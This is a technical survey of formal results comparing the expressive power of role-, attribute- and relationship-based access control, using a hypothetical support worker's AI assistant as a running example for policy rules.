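# Formal expressiveness results comparing role-, attribute- and relationship-based access control

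## Roles, attributes, relationships and five example rules

Access control determines which people and programs may perform which actions on which resources. An access control model defines the kinds of facts that a rule may use. Role-based access control (RBAC) uses the roles a person holds, such as nurse or cashier. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) uses named values, such as a user's department, a file's sensitivity or the time of day. Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) uses the connections between requester and resource, such as the requester being a friend of a photo's owner. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to prove which policies each kind of model can and cannot express.

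### Requests, policies and states

Dana, a hypothetical customer support worker, has an AI assistant that acts with her authority. The assistant makes tool calls, each of which names a function, such as `lookup_order`, and supplies arguments, such as an order number. A policy engine checks each call before it runs and allows or refuses it.

Crampton and Sellwood (2018), in *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching*, write a request as a triple (s, o, a), in which subject s asks to perform action a on object o. A policy is the set of rules that determines whether a request is allowed, and the policy decision point is the algorithm that computes that decision. A separate component, the policy enforcement point, then allows or blocks the action.

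Whether Dana or the assistant is the subject depends on the definition. The RBAC standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed in 2001 defines a user as a human being, though it notes that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". NIST's later *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) accepts software as a subject, but adds that every operation a computer performs must be on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority for it. *A Unified Attribute-Based Access Control Model Covering DAC, MAC and RBAC* (Jin, Krishnan and Sandhu) fits this case best because it separates users from the subjects that users create to act for them. Dana is then the user and the assistant's session is a subject. The policy can limit the session to what Dana holds, so that it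 never has a role she lacks.

The answer to a request also depends on stored data. In *A Theory for Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models*, Tripunitara and Li define a protection state as all the information necessary for access decisions at a given time, such as who has which role, which values the attributes have, and which edges the graph contains. A query is a yes-or-no question about a state. The question is usually whether the state allows a given access, but it can also be about something else, such as whether everyone with access to a file is an employee. Tripunitara and Li write γ ⊢ q when the answer to query q in state γ is yes.

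### Discretionary and mandatory control

Two older styles of access control date from the early 1970s, and much of the literature uses them as test cases. Under discretionary access control, the owner of an object decides who may use it. Jin and colleagues interpret this as owner-controlled access lists. Each object o has a set reader(o), which only the object's owner may edit, and a subject may read o exactly when the user who created the subject is in reader(o). Under mandatory access control, owners do not have this choice. The system gives every subject a clearance and every object a sensitivity label, both from one ordered set of levels. A subject may read an object only if sensitivity(o) ≤ clearance(s), and may write to it only if clearance(s) ≤ sensitivity(o) or, in a stricter variant, only if the two are equal. The write condition is meant to stop a subject that has read secret material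 from copying it into a public file.

### The three models

Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, build RBAC from sets of users, roles and permissions, where a permission is an approval to perform an operation on one or more protected objects. Two relations connect the sets:

- UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES assigns users to roles.
- PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES assigns permissions to roles.

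User u holds permission p exactly when some role r satisfies both (u, r) ∈ UA and (p, r) ∈ PA. Both relations are many-to-many. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) points out that a user group is usually just a set of users, whereas a role ties a set of users to a set of permissions.

A role hierarchy adds a partial order on roles. If r₁ ≥ r₂, the senior role r₁ acquires all permissions of r₂, and everyone in r₁ counts as a user of r₂. User u then has permission p exactly when there are roles r₁ ≥ r₂ with (u, r₁) ∈ UA and (p, r₂) ∈ PA. For example, a cashier supervisor gets the cashier's permissions without anyone listing them twice. The standard also has sessions, in which a user can activate some of their roles and gets only the permissions of those roles. Separation-of-duty constraints each specify a set of roles and a number n. Static constraints forbid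 assigning any user n or more roles from the set, and dynamic constraints forbid a user from having n or more of them active in one session.

Core RBAC does not record why a particular user should have access to a particular object. In Crampton and Sellwood's example, a user who asks to read a patient's records must be a doctor, but should also be one of that patient's doctors. An administrator could create a role for each patient's care team, but the number of roles then grows towards the number of users, and roles no longer save administrative work.

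In the ABAC model of Jin and colleagues, an attribute is a function that takes a user, subject or object and returns either one value or a set of values from a fixed finite range. For each permission p, the policy contains a formula Authorization_p(s, o) that is true or false depending on the attribute values of the subject and the object. The formula may use "and", "or" and "not", test set membership, compare two values or two sets, and quantify over the members of a set. Hu and colleagues define ABAC in prose and also let a decision depend on attributes of the requested operation and on environment conditions such as time, location or threat level. In their example, a rule lets all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. The rule names no individual nurse or record, so a new nurse needs only the right attribute values and the rule stays the same.

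ReBAC stores facts as edges. Crampton and Sellwood define a system graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of entities (people, files, folders, teams) and each edge in E ⊆ V × V × R has a label from a set R of relationship names. A path condition π describes a chain of labels. G, u, v ⊨ π means that u and v satisfy π in G, and the main clauses are:

- G, u, v ⊨ r if there is an edge labelled r from u to v.
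- G, u, v ⊨ π ; π′ if some entity w has G, u, w ⊨ π and G, w, v ⊨ π′.
- G, u, v ⊨ π⁺ if π holds between u and v once, or several times in sequence.
- G, u, v ⊨ π̄ if π holds from v to u, that is, in reverse.

A request (s, o, a) matches π if G, s, o ⊨ π. One set of rules maps the request to "principals", which resemble roles but depend on the path between the subject and the object. A second set then specifies which actions each principal may perform. So the same person can be a student on one course and a teaching assistant on another, with different access to coursework in each.

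These definitions are representative, but Ahmed, Sandhu and Park note in *Classifying and Comparing Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control* that neither ABAC nor ReBAC has a consensus model. The choice of definition can determine the result of a comparison, most clearly with what they call an entity attribute, whose value is another entity in the system. Attributes can follow a chain of relationships if owner(photo) can return a person and a rule can then evaluate friend(owner(photo)), but not if they can return only values such as ages and job titles. A theorem about ABAC therefore holds for the definition it uses and may not hold for others.

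### Five rules for Dana's assistant

Five rules for Dana's assistant call on noticeably different features:

- **R1.** Holders of the support role may call `lookup_order`. This needs role membership and nothing more.
- **R2.** The assistant may call `issue_refund` if the amount is at most 100 and its currency matches the order's. This needs attributes of the requested operation, and a comparison of one of them with an attribute of the order.
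- **R3.** The assistant may call `read_doc` if Dana is a viewer of a folder that contains the document at any depth. This needs a path condition with repetition.
- **R4.** An email that carries customer data may go only to an approved domain. This needs a label for what the message contains and a test of whether the recipient's domain belongs to a set.
- **R5.** Once a session has read a confidential document, it may not send email outside the company. This needs a state that the assistant's own calls change.

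Not every ABAC model can express R2 directly, although it looks like a simple ABAC rule. The authorisation formulas of Jin and colleagues use only subject and object attributes, so they cannot include the amount of a proposed refund unless the system first stores the refund as an object. Under the definition of Hu and colleagues, the amount is an attribute of the operation, so R2 can be expressed without this step.

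The path condition for R3 can be written as viewer ; contains⁺. Suppose the graph has a "viewer" edge from Dana to the folder Support, a "contains" edge from Support to the folder Refunds, and another from Refunds to the document `limits.txt`. Dana and `limits.txt` match because the first edge satisfies "viewer" and the other two, in sequence, satisfy "contains⁺". They would still match if someone moved the document ten folders further down. Without the plus sign, an administrator would need a separate condition for each depth, and no finite list of those covers every folder tree.

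R4 restricts only messages that carry customer data. If carriesCustomerData(m) is true, then domain(m) must be in the approved set. The rule is easy to express, but labeling messages correctly is hard. Hu and colleagues observe that objects may get their attributes from their creator or from automated scanning tools, and either source can be wrong. If the assistant paraphrases a customer's address into an email and nothing sets the label, the policy decision point will apply R4 correctly to an incorrect label, and a more expressive rule language would not fix that error.

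Unlike the other four rules, R5 depends on what has already happened. One way to enforce it is to set a flag on the session when `read_doc` returns a confidential document, and refuse outside email while the flag is on. Ahmed and colleagues call such an attribute mutable because it changes as a side effect of access, not only when an administrator edits it. Older mechanisms do not enforce R5 exactly. Mandatory control with fixed labels would bar a session with confidential clearance from outside email from the start, even if it never opened a confidential document. Dynamic separation of duty could stop a session from having a "confidential reader" role and an "outside mailer" role active together, but the session could drop the first role and then take up the second.

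Mutability is not obviously an advantage of attributes over relationships, either. Ahmed and colleagues treat it as irrelevant to their comparison of the two. Crampton and Sellwood let the authorisation system add edges to its graph as it runs, and these edges could record the same history.

### Three levels of comparison

"Model A can express everything model B can" has at least three readings, and they give different verdicts.

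Under the weakest reading, another model can express a policy if it can allow exactly the same requests in one fixed state, such as today's data. If the set of possible requests is finite, plain RBAC can always do this by giving each user a private role with exactly the permissions that user has in that state. R3 becomes a list of the documents Dana can reach today. R2 becomes one permission for each combination of order and permitted amount, so a limit of 100.00, counted in hundredths, requires 10,000 permissions per order. At this level the models differ in policy size but hardly at all in what they can express.

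Under a stricter reading, a single policy must give the right decisions in every state, whatever the data. The list of Dana's documents then fails as soon as a colleague adds a file to the folder. *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies* (Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer, 2026) makes this precise for policies made of rules over yes-or-no conditions. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ possible situations, one for each combination of true and false, and the meaning of a policy is the set of situations in which it permits access. Two policies are equivalent if those sets are equal.

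Suppose that one policy permits access when condition c₁ holds and c₃ does not, and also when c₂ holds and c₃ does not. Another has a permit rule for c₁, a permit rule for c₂ and a deny rule for c₃ that overrides both. Both policies permit access in the same three of the eight possible combinations of true and false. The method is general because a condition can be anything that is true or false, such as "the subject's role is student" or "the subject owns the folder that contains the object". However, it only shows what follows from the ways of combining conditions, and does not show whether a language can state a given condition, such as the one in R3.

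The most demanding reading also covers how the system behaves as its state changes. Tripunitara and Li define an access control scheme as a tuple ⟨Γ, Q, ⊢, Ψ⟩, where Γ is a set of states, Q is a set of queries, ⊢ is the relation that determines the answer to each query in each state, and Ψ is a set of state-transition rules. One can then ask whether some reachable state allows a given access, or whether every reachable state does. Suppose that in one company only a manager may add people to the support role, while in another any member of the role may add anyone. R1 reads the same in both companies and yields the same decisions in any given state. But an outside contractor could end up calling `lookup_order` without a manager's involvement only in the second company.

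Tripunitara and Li give a starker example of two schemes that would look the same if only their states were compared. The Graham-Denning scheme and the HRU scheme (named after Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman) both store their state as an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object and a set of rights in each cell. Graham-Denning allows only a few specific ways to transfer rights, whereas HRU lets the designer write arbitrary commands of the form "if these rights are present, make these changes". An algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether a subject could ever obtain a given right under Graham-Denning, but no algorithm can determine this in general under HRU.

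Tripunitara and Li conclude that a meaningful theory of expressive power must include the rules for change, and they build their notion of a reduction between schemes on that basis. An earlier approach by Bertino and colleagues translates only the states of two models into a common logic. Tripunitara and Li concede that it captures structural differences their own theory misses, such as the layer of roles between users and permissions. Which reading to use depends on the question. An engineer moving a fixed set of rules from one policy engine to another mostly cares about decisions over all states. Someone who has to guarantee that Dana's assistant can never obtain a certain access also needs the rules for change.

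## What counts as a proof that one model expresses another

Most proofs that one access control model is at least as expressive as another use a simulation, a translation that lets one system do the job of another. Researchers define simulation differently, so their results can look contradictory. Sandhu and several co-authors simulated a range of discretionary schemes in RBAC and concluded that RBAC is at least as expressive as those schemes. Tripunitara and Li later proved that RBAC with a published administrative model cannot simulate one of the simplest discretionary schemes. The two findings are compatible because they use different definitions.

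### Where the definitions differ

Tripunitara and Li find that proofs that one model expresses another differ in three ways. One is whether the translation covers only a system's states, as Bertino and colleagues' does, or also the rules for changing them, as most do.

Definitions also differ on whether a translation must preserve security properties. Comparisons among access-matrix schemes usually require that the original system can reach an unsafe state exactly when its translation can. Osborn, Sandhu and Munawer did not require this when they compared RBAC with discretionary and mandatory access control. Their interest was practical, because if RBAC can simulate the other two, a vendor can build one trusted RBAC component and configure it to enforce all three. Tripunitara and Li call this approach the implementation paradigm, because it tests only whether an implementation of one scheme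 can be used to implement another.

The remaining difference is how many steps the simulating system may take to reproduce one change in the original. Chander, Dean and Mitchell allow one step in their strong simulations and a constant number in their weak ones. Under that limit, they proved that a trust-management scheme, in which access depends on statements that different parties make about each other, is more expressive than access control lists, because a single new statement can require an unbounded number of edits to the lists. Sandhu and Ganta set no limit, and they argued that two access-matrix schemes are equally expressive using a simulation with an unbounded number of steps, which would not meet Chander, Dean and Mitchell's standard.

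### Two kinds of reduction

Tripunitara and Li first decide which security questions a translation should preserve, then derive the restrictions it must satisfy to preserve them, rather than choosing the restrictions by taste.

In an access control scheme ⟨Γ, Q, ⊢, Ψ⟩, each transition rule ψ in Ψ determines which states can directly follow a given state. A state is reachable from γ if zero or more such changes lead to it. A security analysis instance then consists of a start state γ, a rule ψ, a query q and a quantifier:

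- With ∃, the instance is true if some reachable state answers yes to q. "Could a contractor ever call `lookup_order`?" has this form.
- With ∀, it is true if every reachable state answers yes to q. "Will Dana always be able to call `lookup_order`?" has this form.

A compositional instance replaces q with a formula that combines queries using "and", "or" and "not". For example, "Could one person ever be able to both request and approve a refund?" is compositional because it concerns two accesses in the same state.

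A mapping σ from scheme A to scheme B sends each state-rule pair in A to a state-rule pair in B, and each query q in A to a query σ(q) in B. It is a **reduction** if, for every state reachable in A and every query q, some state reachable in B gives the same answer to σ(q) as the A state gives to q, and the same holds from B to A. It is a **state-matching reduction** if, for every state reachable in A, a single state reachable in B gives the same answers to all the queries, and vice versa. An ordinary reduction may use a different matching state for each query.

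One theorem shows that a mapping preserves the answer to every security analysis instance if and only if it is a reduction. A second shows that a mapping preserves the answer to every compositional instance if and only if it is a state-matching reduction.

To prove the second theorem, suppose that σ is a state-matching reduction and that a formula is true in some reachable state of A. Each query in the formula has the same answer in that state's counterpart in B, so the translated formula is true there. The same argument works from B to A. It also covers ∀ instances, since a ∀ instance is false exactly when its formula is false in some reachable state.

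For the other direction, suppose that a reachable state of A has no counterpart in B. Joining every query that is true in that state and the negation of every query that is false in it with "and" gives a formula that is true in A's state. The formula's translation is true in no reachable state of B, so σ has changed the answer to a compositional instance. The same construction works if the unmatched state is in B. The proof of the theorem for ordinary reductions is similar, but uses a single query instead of the formula.

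That formula can be infinitely long if the scheme has infinitely many queries. Tripunitara and Li acknowledge that if analysts use only finite formulas, a state-matching reduction may be more than they need. A proof that no such reduction exists therefore does not always yield a question an auditor could write down.

### A file with exactly one owner

A system with two queries is enough to show that the definitions differ. In scheme A, either Dana or Erik owns a file, but not both, and the only possible change is for the owner to transfer it to the other. Scheme B has an "owner" role, and an administrator can add or remove one member at a time. The only queries in either scheme are whether Dana is an owner and whether Erik is.

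| Owners | Dana? | Erik? | Reachable in A | Reachable in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana only | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Erik only | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Nobody | no | no | no | yes |
| Both | yes | yes | no | yes |

Mapping each query to the query of the same name gives a reduction. Both of A's states also occur in B, so that direction is immediate. In the other direction, the answer for both Dana and Erik is "no" in B's state with no owner. Dana's "no" matches A's state in which Erik owns the file, and Erik's "no" matches the state in which Dana owns it. Any question about one person gets the same answer in both schemes, because either person could own the file and neither is certain always to own it.

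No state-matching reduction exists, however the queries are mapped. The two queries have different answers in every state of A, so they must map to different queries in B. In B's empty state, the answer to both of those is "no", but no state of A gives "no" for both. In practice, the file can end up without an owner in B but not in A.

### Four results

The ownership example simplifies one of Tripunitara and Li's theorems. Their discretionary scheme gives each object one owner, who can grant rights over it or transfer ownership. They compare it with RBAC under ARBAC97, an administrative model in which holders of administrative roles can change user assignments, permission assignments and the role hierarchy within set ranges. The discretionary scheme can be reduced to RBAC by creating a role for each combination of object and right, such as "owner of file 7" or "reader of file 7", and turning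 each right in the access matrix into membership of the matching role. To transfer ownership, an administrator revokes one membership and assigns another.

There is no state-matching reduction from the discretionary scheme to ARBAC97. A transfer of ownership changes the answer to one query from yes to no and the answer to another from no to yes. No single ARBAC97 operation can do both, because each operation either only adds something or only removes something. Any translation into ARBAC97 must therefore pass through a state in which the ownership queries have a combination of answers that is impossible in the discretionary scheme.

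This is evidence against the unqualified claim that RBAC is more expressive than discretionary control, but it does not settle how expressive roles are in general. Tripunitara and Li point out that RBAC alone specifies what a state looks like but not how it may change, so it needs an administrative model to be a complete scheme. They leave open whether another sensible administrative model would allow a state-matching reduction. A single command that swapped one role member for another would remove the particular obstacle their proof uses.

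In a second theorem, Tripunitara and Li prove that there is no state-matching reduction from a simple version of the trust-management language RT to the HRU scheme. In this version of RT, a principal can state that someone belongs to one of its roles, or that everyone in another role does. Many had seen a sign of great expressive power in HRU's freely written commands, which can simulate a Turing machine and so make its safety problem undecidable. Tripunitara and Li added this result later; *Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models* (2004) presented only the other three.

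The proof starts with an empty role and n people. For each person, it uses the query "does this role contain nobody except, possibly, this person?" While the role is empty, all n answers are yes. Once the first person joins, only the query about that person still gets a yes, so a single statement has changed n − 1 answers. In every RT state, either all n answers are yes or at most one is. For large enough n, no HRU command can change n − 1 of the corresponding answers at once. The HRU system must therefore pass through a state in which some answers are no but at least two are yes, and no RT state matches it.

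There is also no state-matching reduction from HRU to this version of RT, because safety is efficiently decidable in RT and undecidable in HRU, so the two schemes are incomparable. But the lack of a reduction from RT to HRU depends on which queries each scheme has. The RT queries compare a role's whole membership with a set of people, while the HRU queries concern one cell of the matrix at a time. Tripunitara and Li treat HRU with richer queries as a different scheme, which the theorem does not cover.

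A state-matching reduction is achievable, and one exists from a restricted form of RBAC to a version of RT. The RBAC scheme uses a limited form of URA97, the part of ARBAC97 that governs which users have which roles. Administrators can assign and revoke users but cannot change permissions or the hierarchy. The conditions for joining a role cannot include "not", and administrators must be able to revoke any role they can assign. The version of RT can also define a role as everyone who belongs to both of two other roles. Each RBAC role becomes an RT role that a system principal defines. Assigning a user adds two statements about that user, and revoking the user removes the statements that put the user in the role.

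An earlier paper by the same two researchers used a weaker translation, in which the translated state could depend on the query, so answering n queries would require translating the system n times. Under the stronger mapping, one translation is enough for every query, including compositional ones.

The fourth result compares the typed access matrix (TAM) with its augmented version, ATAM. TAM resembles HRU but gives every object a fixed type. Its commands can check only that a right is present, while ATAM's can also check that a right is absent. Sandhu and Ganta showed how to simulate ATAM in TAM, but they suspected that the extra check was useful in practice and asked whether anyone could formalise this. Tripunitara and Li answer by proving that no state-matching reduction from ATAM to TAM exists if ATAM also has queries of the form "is right r absent from this cell?"

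The proof depends on what happens when ATAM creates a subject. The answer to any query about a nonexistent subject is no, whether the query tests for the presence or absence of a right. When the system already has many subjects, a new one adds many empty cells to the access matrix, and the answers to all the absence queries about those cells change to yes at once. TAM's queries test only for presence, so one TAM command can change no more answers to yes than the number of rights it enters.

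The proof supports a narrower conclusion than its description suggests. Its ATAM system has only two commands, one to create a subject and one to add a right, and neither tests for an absent right. The schemes differ here because ATAM's queries can check whether a right is absent, not because its commands can. Tripunitara and Li say it is still open whether a state-matching reduction exists when TAM has the same queries.

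### RBAC inside strict discretionary control

In almost every comparison, the implementation paradigm makes it much easier for one model to count as expressing another. Tripunitara and Li make the paradigm concrete as a program that has access to an implementation of scheme B and must behave exactly like an implementation of scheme A. Without further conditions, this requirement is trivial to meet, because the program could ignore B and implement A by itself. One remedy is to give the program only a constant amount of memory, so that it has to store the state in B.

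Even then, they can simulate RBAC in strict discretionary control, where only an object's owner can grant rights over it and ownership never changes. A subject called admin creates and owns everything. Users and roles are subjects, permissions are objects, and the right c in a cell means "connected". When someone assigns user u to role r, the program makes admin grant u the right c over r. It then searches the matrix for cases where s is connected to o₁ and o₁ to o₂, grants s the right c over o₂, and repeats until nothing changes. This connects u directly to every permission of r. When someone removes an assignment, the program clears the connections and recomputes them.

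Munawer and Sandhu had already simulated ATAM in RBAC under a similarly loose notion of simulation. Together, the two constructions imply that strict discretionary control is as expressive as ATAM, even though safety is undecidable in ATAM and trivial to decide in strict discretionary control. This is possible because the program outside the scheme enforces RBAC's rules for change. Strict discretionary control alone would let admin, who owns every object, grant any access to anyone.

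Tripunitara and Li find it hard to justify solving this problem with tighter limits on the program. If the program could use only a bounded number of commands per change, HRU could not simulate RBAC, since assigning one role can add an unbounded number of rights to the matrix. But HRU can check an access by looking in a single cell, while a simple RBAC implementation has to collect the user's roles and then their permissions. Limiting only updates would count HRU's extra work on updates without counting RBAC's extra work on access checks.

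### Fitting the definition to the deployment

Hinrichs and colleagues argued in 2013 against state-matching reductions as the general standard, because many applications do not need to preserve every compositional question and some need other guarantees. Their alternative, parameterized expressiveness, starts with a fairly weak simulation to which an analyst adds the properties that matter. The translated system must determine the answer to every query in the original, but it may use several of its own queries to answer one. The analyst can then require it to decide access requests in its normal way, without a special translation. The analyst can also forbid it to hide information inside strings such as user names, or to use administrative commands to carry out an ordinary user's action.

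The wider project behind this work compares systems against a workload rather than each other. In *Foundations of Application-Sensitive Access Control Evaluation*, Hinrichs, Lee and colleagues first ask which schemes can implement the workload and then how well those implementations work. Garrison (2015) justifies this approach in *Techniques for Application-Aware Suitability Analysis of Access Control Systems* by arguing that if two systems can both do what an application needs, the more expressive one offers little extra benefit. It may also be slower, harder to write policies for and harder to reason about.

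Garrison and Lee (2015), in *Decomposing, Comparing, and Synthesizing Access Control Expressiveness Simulations*, break the various notions of simulation into separate properties. Both had worked on parameterized expressiveness. They require a simulation of system S in system T to be implementable, which means that it consists of three functions:

- A state mapping takes each state of S to one state of T.
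- A command mapping takes a command of S and the current state of T, and returns a sequence of commands for T.
- A query decider takes a query of S and the current state of T, and returns true or false.

This rules out simulations whose changes to the policy depend on which question will come later. Such a simulation may prove something about what T can do, but nobody could use it to replace S with T.

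Garrison and Lee then express six notions from the literature as combinations of properties. Besides those above, the six include one from Ganta's 1996 dissertation and one that Ammann, Lipton and Sandhu used to compare systems in which an object can have only one parent with systems in which it can have several. Forward reachability means that T can follow every change that S can make. Bidirectional reachability also requires every state that T can enter to have a counterpart reachable in S.

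| Notion | What matching states share | Reachability | Main additional condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandhu, Munawer and Ganta | Answers to access requests | Forward | None |
| Chander, Dean and Mitchell (weak) | Answers to access requests | Forward | Command mapping ignores the current state |
| Ganta | Answers to access requests | Bidirectional | Intermediate states allow no new combinations of accesses |
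| Parameterized expressiveness (baseline) | Answers to all queries | Forward | Query decider uses only answers to T's queries |
| State-matching reduction | Answers to all queries | Bidirectional | Each query maps to one query |
| Ammann, Lipton and Sandhu | The stored sets and relations themselves | Bidirectional | T decides access requests in its normal way |

Sandhu, Munawer and Ganta's notion is the weakest. The state-matching reduction is stronger than both that notion and the baseline of parameterized expressiveness, but incomparable with the other three. For example, it preserves more queries than Chander and colleagues' simulation, but lets the command mapping depend on the state, which their simulation does not allow. A theorem proved with a state-matching reduction therefore may not hold under every other notion.

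The transfer of ownership shows how the choice depends on the deployment. Suppose an RBAC system revokes Dana's ownership and then assigns Erik's. If the system locks its data until both commands finish, no user can observe the state in between. If users can reach the system only through the simulating program, Garrison and Lee consider forward reachability sufficient. But if administrators can also issue the system's own commands, one of them could stop halfway and leave the file without an owner, so bidirectional reachability matters. Revoking first also satisfies Ganta's condition on intermediate states, because the state in between allows nothing new, whereas assigning first would violate it by briefly giving the file two owners.

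Combining two simulations can also lose a property that each has on its own. If T simulates S with a quadratic increase in storage, and S simulates a third system U with a quadratic increase, then simulating U in T through S may need storage that grows with the fourth power of U's. Garrison and Lee therefore call T at least as expressive as S, for a chosen set of properties, only if T can simulate every system that S can, with both simulations satisfying those properties.

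Even a state-matching reduction does not cover questions about the order of events. Tripunitara and Li give the example of an auditor who asks whether Alice obtained write access to a file only after her husband Bob gained privileged access. Two systems can have matching states and still differ in how they reach them. This matters for R5, which forbids outside email after a session has read a confidential document. If the state includes a flag that records the read, a query can check it, but if that information is only in the order of past calls, matching the states is not enough.

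### Kinds of evidence

Much of the evidence about roles, attributes and relationships does not take the form of a simulation between complete schemes. The main kinds support different conclusions:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding by construction | One model can reproduce another's decisions | That no encoding exists in the other direction, or that state changes also match |
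| Exact characterisation | Precisely which policies a set of rule-combining features can express | Whether a language can state the individual conditions |
| Logical separation | No policy in a language gives the right decisions in every state | That the policy is out of reach on one fixed set of data |
| Formal semantics of a deployed language | What each policy means | That the software implements that meaning correctly |
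| Complexity and size results | How analysis time or policy length grows in the worst case | The cost for typical policies |
| Experiments with AI agents | How a policy engine performs on the tasks and attacks tested | That it would stop an untested attack |

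## Constructions that encode discretionary, mandatory and role-based control with attributes

A role is a property of the person who holds it, so a system can store it as an attribute. *Distributed Authorization in IoT and Edge Cybersecurity* calls ABAC broader than RBAC for this reason. *XACML v3.0 Core and Hierarchical Role Based Access Control (RBAC) Profile*, from the standards body OASIS, expresses flat and hierarchical roles in XACML, OASIS's deployed attribute-based policy language, without any extension.

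A full encoding must also capture the rules for which roles a session may activate in RBAC, and for who may create and relabel objects in the discretionary and mandatory models. Jin and colleagues therefore built ABACα, an attribute-based model with "just sufficient" features to configure all three older models. They put the phrase in quotation marks themselves because they have no formal measure of sufficiency.

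### Users, subjects and objects in ABACα

ABACα is the ABAC model introduced earlier, in which users, the subjects they start and objects all have attribute functions with finite ranges. SubCreator(s) returns the user who started subject s. Administrators set the users' attributes. A user then sets the attributes of each subject he or she starts, and a subject sets those of each object it creates. The policy consists of four kinds of formula:

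- **Authorization_p** determines access from the attributes of the subject and the object.
- **ConstrSub** determines whether a user may give a subject certain attribute values. It can refer to the user's attributes and the proposed values.
- **ConstrObj** determines whether a subject may create an object with certain values. It can refer to the subject's attributes and the proposed values.
- **ConstrObjMod** determines whether a subject may change an existing object's values. It can also refer to the object's current values.

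To obtain one of the older models, a security architect chooses the attributes and fills in the formulas. In the configurations below, v is the value that someone proposes for an attribute:

| | Owner-controlled lists | Mandatory control | Flat RBAC | Hierarchical RBAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User attributes | none | uclearance | urole | urole |
| Subject attributes | none | sclearance | srole | srole |
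| Object attributes | reader, writer, createdby | sensitivity | rrole, wrole | rrole, wrole |
| s may read o if | SubCreator(s) ∈ reader(o) | sensitivity(o) ≤ sclearance(s) | ∃r ∈ srole(s). r ∈ rrole(o) | ∃r₁ ∈ srole(s). ∃r₂ ∈ rrole(o). r₂ ≤ r₁ |
| u may give a subject v if | nothing to set | v ≤ uclearance(u) | v ⊆ urole(u) | ∀r₁ ∈ v. ∃r₂ ∈ urole(u). r₁ ≤ r₂ |
| s may create an object if | createdby is set to SubCreator(s) | sclearance(s) ≤ v | never | never |
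| s may change o's attributes if | createdby(o) = SubCreator(s) | never | never | never |

The discretionary configuration needs no user or subject attributes because it uses only identities. In the mandatory configuration, all three attributes take values from one lattice, a partially ordered set in which any two labels have a lowest label above both and a highest label below both. A user may start a subject with a clearance below their own, but the subject may create objects only at or above its own clearance.

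In the RBAC configurations, rrole(o) is the set of roles that may read o. It replaces the relation PA, which assigns permissions to roles, and stores the same information with the objects. To find everything a role may do, an administrator has to search the attributes of every object.

The flat configuration can express R1, which lets holders of the support role call `lookup_order`. Treat the tool as an object, add a permission "call", and give the tool an attribute crole with the value {support}. The rule is then

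Authorization_call(s, o) ≡ ∃r ∈ srole(s). r ∈ crole(o).

Suppose Dana has urole = {support, returns}. She may start her assistant's session with srole = {support}, because that is a subset of her roles, and the session may then call `lookup_order`. If she starts it with srole = {returns}, the same call fails, even though Dana is in the support role. The tool's attribute has to contain the role name because ABACα's formulas cannot contain constants, so "support ∈ srole(s)" is not a legal rule.

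### What the encoding preserves

These configurations cover restricted versions of the older models. The discretionary version uses access lists with one owner per object. The mandatory version has tranquility, meaning that subject and object labels never change. The RBAC version includes sessions and hierarchies but not separation of duty.

Jin (2014), in *Attribute-Based Access Control Models and Implementation in Cloud Infrastructure as a Service*, proved that flat RBAC and its ABACα configuration are equally expressive by giving a state-matching reduction in each direction. The proof maps each RBAC session to a subject. Activating role r updates the subject's attribute from srole(s) to srole(s) ∪ {r}, and deactivating r removes it. In the other direction, a single ABACα update can replace a whole set of roles, so the reduction translates it into a sequence of role activations and deactivations.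 After each step, a session has a given role in RBAC exactly when the corresponding subject has that role in ABACα.

In this proof, the state changes only when users change their own sessions. Assignments of users to roles and of permissions to roles stay fixed. Jin notes that Tripunitara and Li's RBAC scheme, by contrast, includes an administrative model. The two companies that differ only in who may add people to the support role would be identical in Jin's proof, so we cannot use it to determine whether a contractor could ever call `lookup_order`. Jin also proposes GURA, a separate model in which holders of administrative roles change user attributes, but the equivalence proof does not include it.

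ABACα ends all of a user's subjects when an administrator changes that user's attributes, so Dana's assistant cannot continue with a role that she has just lost. Jin later describes gentler alternatives, such as letting a subject finish its current task, but this would leave the assistant with permissions that Dana no longer has.

Jin says that proofs for the other configurations would be similar but does not give them, and the details matter. In the 2012 discretionary configuration, an owner may change any attribute of the object, including createdby, and can therefore give the object away. Jin's 2014 definition of discretionary control forbids transfers, so his new configuration requires createdby to keep its old value. The earlier version could transfer ownership in a way that ARBAC97 cannot. Because createdby holds exactly one user, a single update replaces Dana with Erik, and the file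 never has two owners or none. Avoiding those intermediate states was the obstacle in Tripunitara and Li's proof about transfers of ownership.

The mandatory configuration has a more serious gap. ABACα applies ConstrSub both when a user starts a subject and when the user later changes its attributes. Suppose Dana, who has a secret clearance, starts a subject at "secret", lets it read a secret file, lowers its clearance to "public" and has it write to a public file. Every step satisfies the formulas, although the write rule is meant to prevent this. Jin and colleagues say that mandatory control does not need changes to subject attributes, but the configuration does not block them. ConstrSub cannot require the clearance to stay the same, because it cannot refer to a subject's current attributes. The encoding is therefore correct only if the implementation disables changes to subject attributes.

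### What ABACβ adds

The successor model, ABACβ, aims to cover the many extensions that researchers have proposed for RBAC. Jin adds five features to ABACα:

- Context attributes describe the system as a whole, such as the time or the current risk level.
- A separate formula governs changes to a subject's attributes after the user has started it.
- A subject's attributes may depend on those of other subjects that the same user started.
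- The formulas may contain constants, arithmetic and set operations.
- Meta-attributes describe attribute values, so that a role, for example, can have an attribute that lists its tasks.

The separate formula fixes the mandatory configuration because it can require a subject's new clearance to equal the old one. Constants let R1 name the support role directly and make dynamic separation of duty easy to state, since a formula can list two conflicting roles and forbid a session from having both.

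Jin lists 34 RBAC variants that ABACβ should cover and gives configurations for six of them, without equivalence proofs. One variant assigns each user a role within an organisation, and another allows a role only at certain times and places. By design, ABACβ excludes mutable attributes, such as the session flag that R5 requires, and static separation of duty, which governs administration.

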